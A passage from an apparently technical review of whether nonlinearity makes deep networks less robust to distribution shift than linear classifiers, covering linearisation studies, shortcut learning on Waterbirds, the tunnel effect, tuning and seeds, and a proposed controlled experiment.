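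The direction of the change depended on the model. In a larger experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones. Recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and the model also chose women more often for jobs. The researchers suggest that earlier training to make the model fair had led it to favour women, and that the generated text reinforced this. The two models differ in both training and design, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size, but it does show that training on a model's own text can strengthen a bias in either direction.

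## What else differs between simple and deep models

Besides nonlinearity, a logistic regression and a deep network usually differ in their inputs, in how researchers train and tune them, and in how much of the test material was already in their training data. Some of these differences change accuracy under distribution shift by more than 10 percentage points. A network's design does not determine how nonlinear it will be after training, so researchers have to measure nonlinearity in the trained network.

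### How nonlinear a trained network is

One test is to make more and more of a trained network linear until its accuracy collapses. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, did this with image networks. After ordinary training, they replaced each ReLU with a function that leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope α. With α at 0 the function is a ReLU, and with α at 1 it is the identity. They then continued training with the penalty

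ω × sum of |1 − α|^0.5,

which pulls the slopes towards 1. A larger ω makes more of the network linear.

They described what remained using the average path length, the number of nonlinear units a signal passes through from input to output, averaged over all routes. In a plain network with 20 layers and 10% of the units in each layer still nonlinear, the average path length is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Residual networks also have connections that skip layers, and a normalised version of the measure gives equal weight to the skip and the layers it bypasses.

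A 56-layer ResNet still had an accuracy of 90.6% on CIFAR-10, down from 92.7%, after its normalised path length was reduced to only 2.7. A ten-layer version would have a path length of about 5. The remaining path length was roughly the same regardless of the network's initial depth, and it was longer for harder tasks. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how nonlinear a function the task requires.

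Nonlinear units can still help during training. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff trained a 56-layer network without skip connections on CIFAR-100 and then linearised it. The linearised network was 54.8% accurate, while a new network trained with the same units linear from the start reached only 45.3%. On the easier CIFAR-10, starting with linear units did no harm. Comparing a linear model with a deep network can thus mix two effects, the nonlinearity of the final function and the help nonlinear units give during training.

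Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, measure how nonlinear each activation function is on the inputs it actually receives. Let X be those inputs and Y the outputs. They find the linear transformation T, plus a constant, that gives X the same mean and spread as Y. They then calculate the distance W that still separates the two distributions:

score = 1 − W(T(X), Y) / √(2 × variance of Y).

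A score of 1 means the function is linear on these inputs, and 0 means it is as nonlinear as possible. For a single input and an activation function that never decreases, the formula reduces to 1 − √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between input and output. The same ReLU can therefore have very different scores on different inputs.

| Inputs spread evenly between | Correlation r | Score |
|---|---|---|
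| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| −1.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

By this measure, leading image networks became more linear from 2012 until 2020, even as their accuracy rose. Vision transformers then reversed the trend and were the most nonlinear networks in the study. In several network families, statistics based on the nonlinearity scores predicted ImageNet accuracy better than size or depth did.

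Both measures describe the units rather than the whole function. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs exactly x, even though each unit has a score of 0.68 on inputs between −1 and 1 and every path contains one nonlinear unit.

Neither paper tested whether more nonlinear networks lose more accuracy under distribution shift. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted fewer linear segments in networks trained to resist attacks, but that result concerns attacks rather than distribution shift. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) comes closer, using a measure based on how a layer's weights interact with its activations. Distribution shifts reduced the separation between classes on this measure, but it captures class separation rather than nonlinearity, so the question remains open.

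### Linear classifiers on learned features

Many "linear" image classifiers are linear only in the features a deep network computes, so they are highly nonlinear in the pixels. The last layer of an image network is usually such a classifier. Researchers can therefore keep the nonlinear part of a network fixed and change only the linear part.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated why networks fail on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the dataset, then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

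| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network whose training backgrounds always matched could recognise birds almost perfectly once the backgrounds were removed. The last row shows a different problem, because that network had no background to exploit in training but still lost 20 points when unfamiliar backgrounds appeared.

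A network's score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", a duck contributes 2, and a forest contributes −3. A duck in a forest then scores −1, so the network misclassifies it. Halving the weight that the last layer gives the background would raise the total to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and correct the prediction without changing the network's features.

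Kirichenko and colleagues propose a correction of this kind, called deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small set of held-out examples with groups of equal size. It matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests, but someone has to label the groups in the held-out set.

The result also refines Shah and colleagues' finding that networks rely entirely on the simplest feature, by showing that a network can represent a feature it ignores in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a logistic regression on their features could often identify the harder picture when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. With photographs of cars and trucks, this worked well only if the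 digit sometimes didn't match the label in training.

Retraining the last layer does not always solve the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data as well and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

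The scale of the features matters too, as it did for the large-valued shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear model. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* describes the effect through the usual penalty on squared weights. Let λₖ be the variance of the features in direction k, and vₖ the weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The penalty is then proportional to

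v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + … .

A direction with a variance of 25 needs one twenty-fifth of the squared weight that a direction with a variance of 1 needs to have the same effect on the output. Whitening makes all the variances equal, so a shortcut in a high-variance direction loses this advantage.

The paper proves how well this works for artificial data like those of Puli and colleagues, which have more noise inputs than examples. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and both features have little noise, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the shortcut about 0.02. This holds whatever the shortcut's original scale.

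Whitening a fine-tuned ResNet-50's features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without group labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut. Whitening helps only if shortcuts lie in high-variance directions, which may not be true of negation words.

These experiments don't change the nonlinear part of the network, but they considerably change how much harm a shortcut does. Some failures of deep networks are therefore failures of the linear classifier at the end. The nonlinear layers may still be partly responsible, because they determine which features have high variance.

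### Later layers and the tunnel effect

Other experiments suggest that a network's later layers can discard information that would be useful on new data, which researchers call the tunnel effect. They test for it by fitting a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer's output. In these studies, "out-of-distribution" usually means a new dataset with different classes, such as flowers or aircraft, and new probes are fitted for each dataset. The test therefore measures how useful the features are for a new task, not how accurate the model is on an old task after a shift.

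Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, probed 64 networks. Their main measure is

performance retained = accuracy from the last layer before the output / accuracy from the best layer.

If the best layer allows 60% accuracy on a new dataset and the last one allows 45%, the network retains 75%.

| Comparison | Performance retained |
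|---|---|
| 11 layers → 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% |
| 75 → 168 parameters per training image | 87.2% → 62.8% |
| No augmentation → random crops and flips in training | 64.3% → 78.4% |
| Early layers shrink the image → they keep its full size | 64.9% → 84.4% |

The first row supports the view that extra depth makes features less transferable. The second row is weaker evidence, because the two networks also differed in architecture. Retention can also exaggerate the harm, since a deeper network's best layer may perform better. On a measure that combines accuracy on the original and new datasets, the 17-layer networks scored 0.25 and the 11-layer networks scored 0.28.

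The strength of the tunnel effect depended largely on how diverse the training data was. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, Harun and colleagues found that increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly weakened the effect. Adding images without adding classes did little. They also tested eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the effect was absent in most of them and weak in the rest. This agrees with the evidence that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data.

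Of the eight variables Harun and colleagues analysed, the choice between a vision transformer and a convolutional network mattered least. This counts somewhat against the claim about nonlinearity, because transformers were the most nonlinear networks in Bouniot and colleagues' study. But nobody measured the nonlinearity of the networks Harun and colleagues trained.

Earlier layers can also do better than later ones when the classes stay the same. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, on every dataset, probes on the layer before the penultimate one were more accurate under distribution shift than probes on the penultimate layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. The more severe the corruption, the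 earlier the best layer was.

This is some evidence for the brittleness claim, since an earlier layer's output has passed through fewer nonlinear steps. But for four vision models with 307 million parameters each, choosing the best location in the network for each of 18 datasets would have added only 1.7 to 4.4 points on average. These figures are an upper limit, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location after seeing the test results. Which part of a layer they probed also mattered at least as much as the layer's depth.

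### Learning rate and tuning

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a network's parameters. Barsbey and colleagues varied it while keeping the architecture fixed, and found that larger rates consistently made networks rely less on shortcuts. In one test, networks had to recognise a digit whose colour was a shortcut. In another, each image contained two digits, and the brighter one was the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates on test images in which the shortcut was no longer informative.

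| Network | Colour as the shortcut | Second digit as the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | 72.7% to 76.1% | 69.3% to 72.5% |
| ResNet18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 85.4% to 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 55.7% to 86.4% | 42.0% to 95.7% |

Accuracy on the coloured digits falls as the networks get deeper when each network uses its worst learning rate, as expected if deeper models are more brittle. But both ResNets beat the simple network by at least 10 points when each network uses its best rate. A researcher who didn't tune the learning rate could reach the wrong conclusion about depth, and the risk is greatest for the largest network.

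Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to large steps inflating a network's scores. Early in training, a network tends to follow the shortcut, so it is right on most examples and wrong on the few exceptions. If 97 examples have a margin of 1 and three exceptions have a margin of −1, the exceptions account for about 11% of the total log-loss. Multiplying all the scores by five raises that share to 96%. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, much as if they had been given more weight.

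Unequal tuning can also bias the result. Gardner and colleagues compared logistic regression, with eight settings, to LightGBM, with 12,544. Suppose all settings were equally good and chance moved each score independently, typically by 1 point. The best logistic regression score would then be about 1.4 points above the average, and the best LightGBM score about 3.9 points above it. Scores on the same test set are not independent, so LightGBM's real advantage from having more settings is probably smaller.

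The data used for tuning also matter. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the robust training methods they reviewed all relied on validation sets with many minority examples. Tuning on such a set uses information about the shift, which fitting an ordinary logistic regression does not.

### Random seeds

Two networks can differ in accuracy under distribution shift even when their design, data and settings are identical. D'Amour and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) trained image networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted image, so researchers can't tell from ordinary test data which of these networks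 will stay accurate under shift.

A single run of each model is therefore weak evidence. If accuracy after a shift has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, even if the two designs are equally robust. Averaging ten runs of each reduces that standard deviation to 1.3 points.

Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has only one best solution, so the random seed doesn't affect the result once training converges. A deep network's results can vary with the seed, so a single deployed network is less predictable than a linear model, even when the two are equally accurate on average.

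### Test data and the degree of shift

A test set may resemble one model's training data but not another's. Odonnat and colleagues note that the pretraining data of large vision models typically include easy test sets, such as Flowers102 and a set of pet photographs. With a linear probe, the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 was 99.6% accurate on Flowers102, compared with 89.9% for a standard vision transformer of the same size. Such overlap may explain part of the difference, though DINOv2 was also better on the other 17 datasets.

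If a share c of the test images was in the training data and the model gets all of those right, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × accuracy on new images.

If 10% of the test images are also in the training data and a model classifies all of those correctly, a model with 70% accuracy on new images will score 73%. Removing the duplicates would correct this error, but it would not make the test equally new to every model. A test on sketches is a large distribution shift for a model trained only on photographs, but hardly a shift for one trained on the web, which has probably seen many sketches.

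The ranking of models can also depend on how large the shift is. Suppose model A errs on 2% of the majority and 40% of a minority, while model B errs on 8% and 20%. Model A has the lower overall error when the minority makes up less than about 23% of the data, and model B does when it makes up more.

| Minority's share of cases | Average error, model A | Average error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 8.6% |
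| 23% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 21.0% | 14.0% |

A is better up to a minority share of about 23%, and B is better above that. Lin and colleagues' formula implies a similar reversal, with the flexible model better only until half of the nonlinear detail is gone. How two models compare also depends on the kind of shift. In Odonnat and colleagues' tests, DINOv2 and AIMv2, two vision models of the same size, were about equally accurate on images with motion blur (87.4% and 87.5%), but DINOv2 was 9 points more accurate on images with speckle noise.

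### A comparison that would isolate nonlinearity

A controlled experiment could vary the slope α from Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff's method. Researchers would train networks with α fixed at 1 (a linear network), 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 (a ReLU network), keeping the layers, starting weights, number of parameters, inputs and training data the same. Hermann and colleagues also swapped activation functions, but with only two or three settings. A graded series would show whether any harm grows with nonlinearity.

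The dial also helps to separate nonlinearity from capacity. If u is the activation function with a slope α below 1, two such units can reproduce a ReLU:

ReLU(x) = [u(x) + α × u(−x)] / (1 − α²).

Wide enough networks with slopes of 0.75 and 0 can therefore represent much the same functions, although the network with a slope of 0.75 starts out much closer to linear. Capacity jumps sharply as soon as the slope falls below 1. To check whether memorisation explains that jump, researchers could repeat the experiment with more input features than training examples, so that even the linear network can usually fit every label.

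They would also need to measure how nonlinear each trained network turned out to be. A measure of the whole function f, rather than its units, is

nonlinearity of f = smallest possible average of (f(x) − w·x − b)² / variance of f(x),

where w and b are the weights and constant of the best linear approximation. The result is 0 for a weighted sum and 1 if no weighted sum does better than a constant. It depends on the inputs. For f(x) = x², it is only 1/16 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1 when they are spread between −1 and 1. Researchers should therefore report it for both the training data and the shifted data.

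The tasks should not favour simple or deep models in advance. With artificial data, researchers can choose whether a weighted sum can extract the core feature, the shortcut, both or neither.

| Core feature | Shortcut | What a linear model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Use either one |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Use only the core feature, so it is safe by design |
| Nonlinear | Linear | Use only the shortcut, so it is certain to fail |
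| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Use neither one |

Only the first row is a fair test of which feature a model prefers. The second and third rows show how much the answer depends on the task, and real datasets probably contain a mixture of all four cases.

For each slope, researchers would try the same learning rates and choose the best one on held-out data from the training distribution. Eight learning rates, ten seeds and five slopes make 400 training runs per task, which is feasible for small networks. The researchers would then compare the models at several degrees of shift and at equal in-distribution accuracy, and record worst-group error and bias amplification. Linearising some of the trained ReLU networks afterwards would show whether any harm comes from the final function or from how nonlinear units affect training.

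If out-of-distribution accuracy fell steadily as α went from 1 to 0 on tasks where both features are linear, that would strongly support the claim. If accuracy fell only when there were more examples than inputs, so that the linear network could not memorise the examples, memorisation would be a better explanation than nonlinearity.
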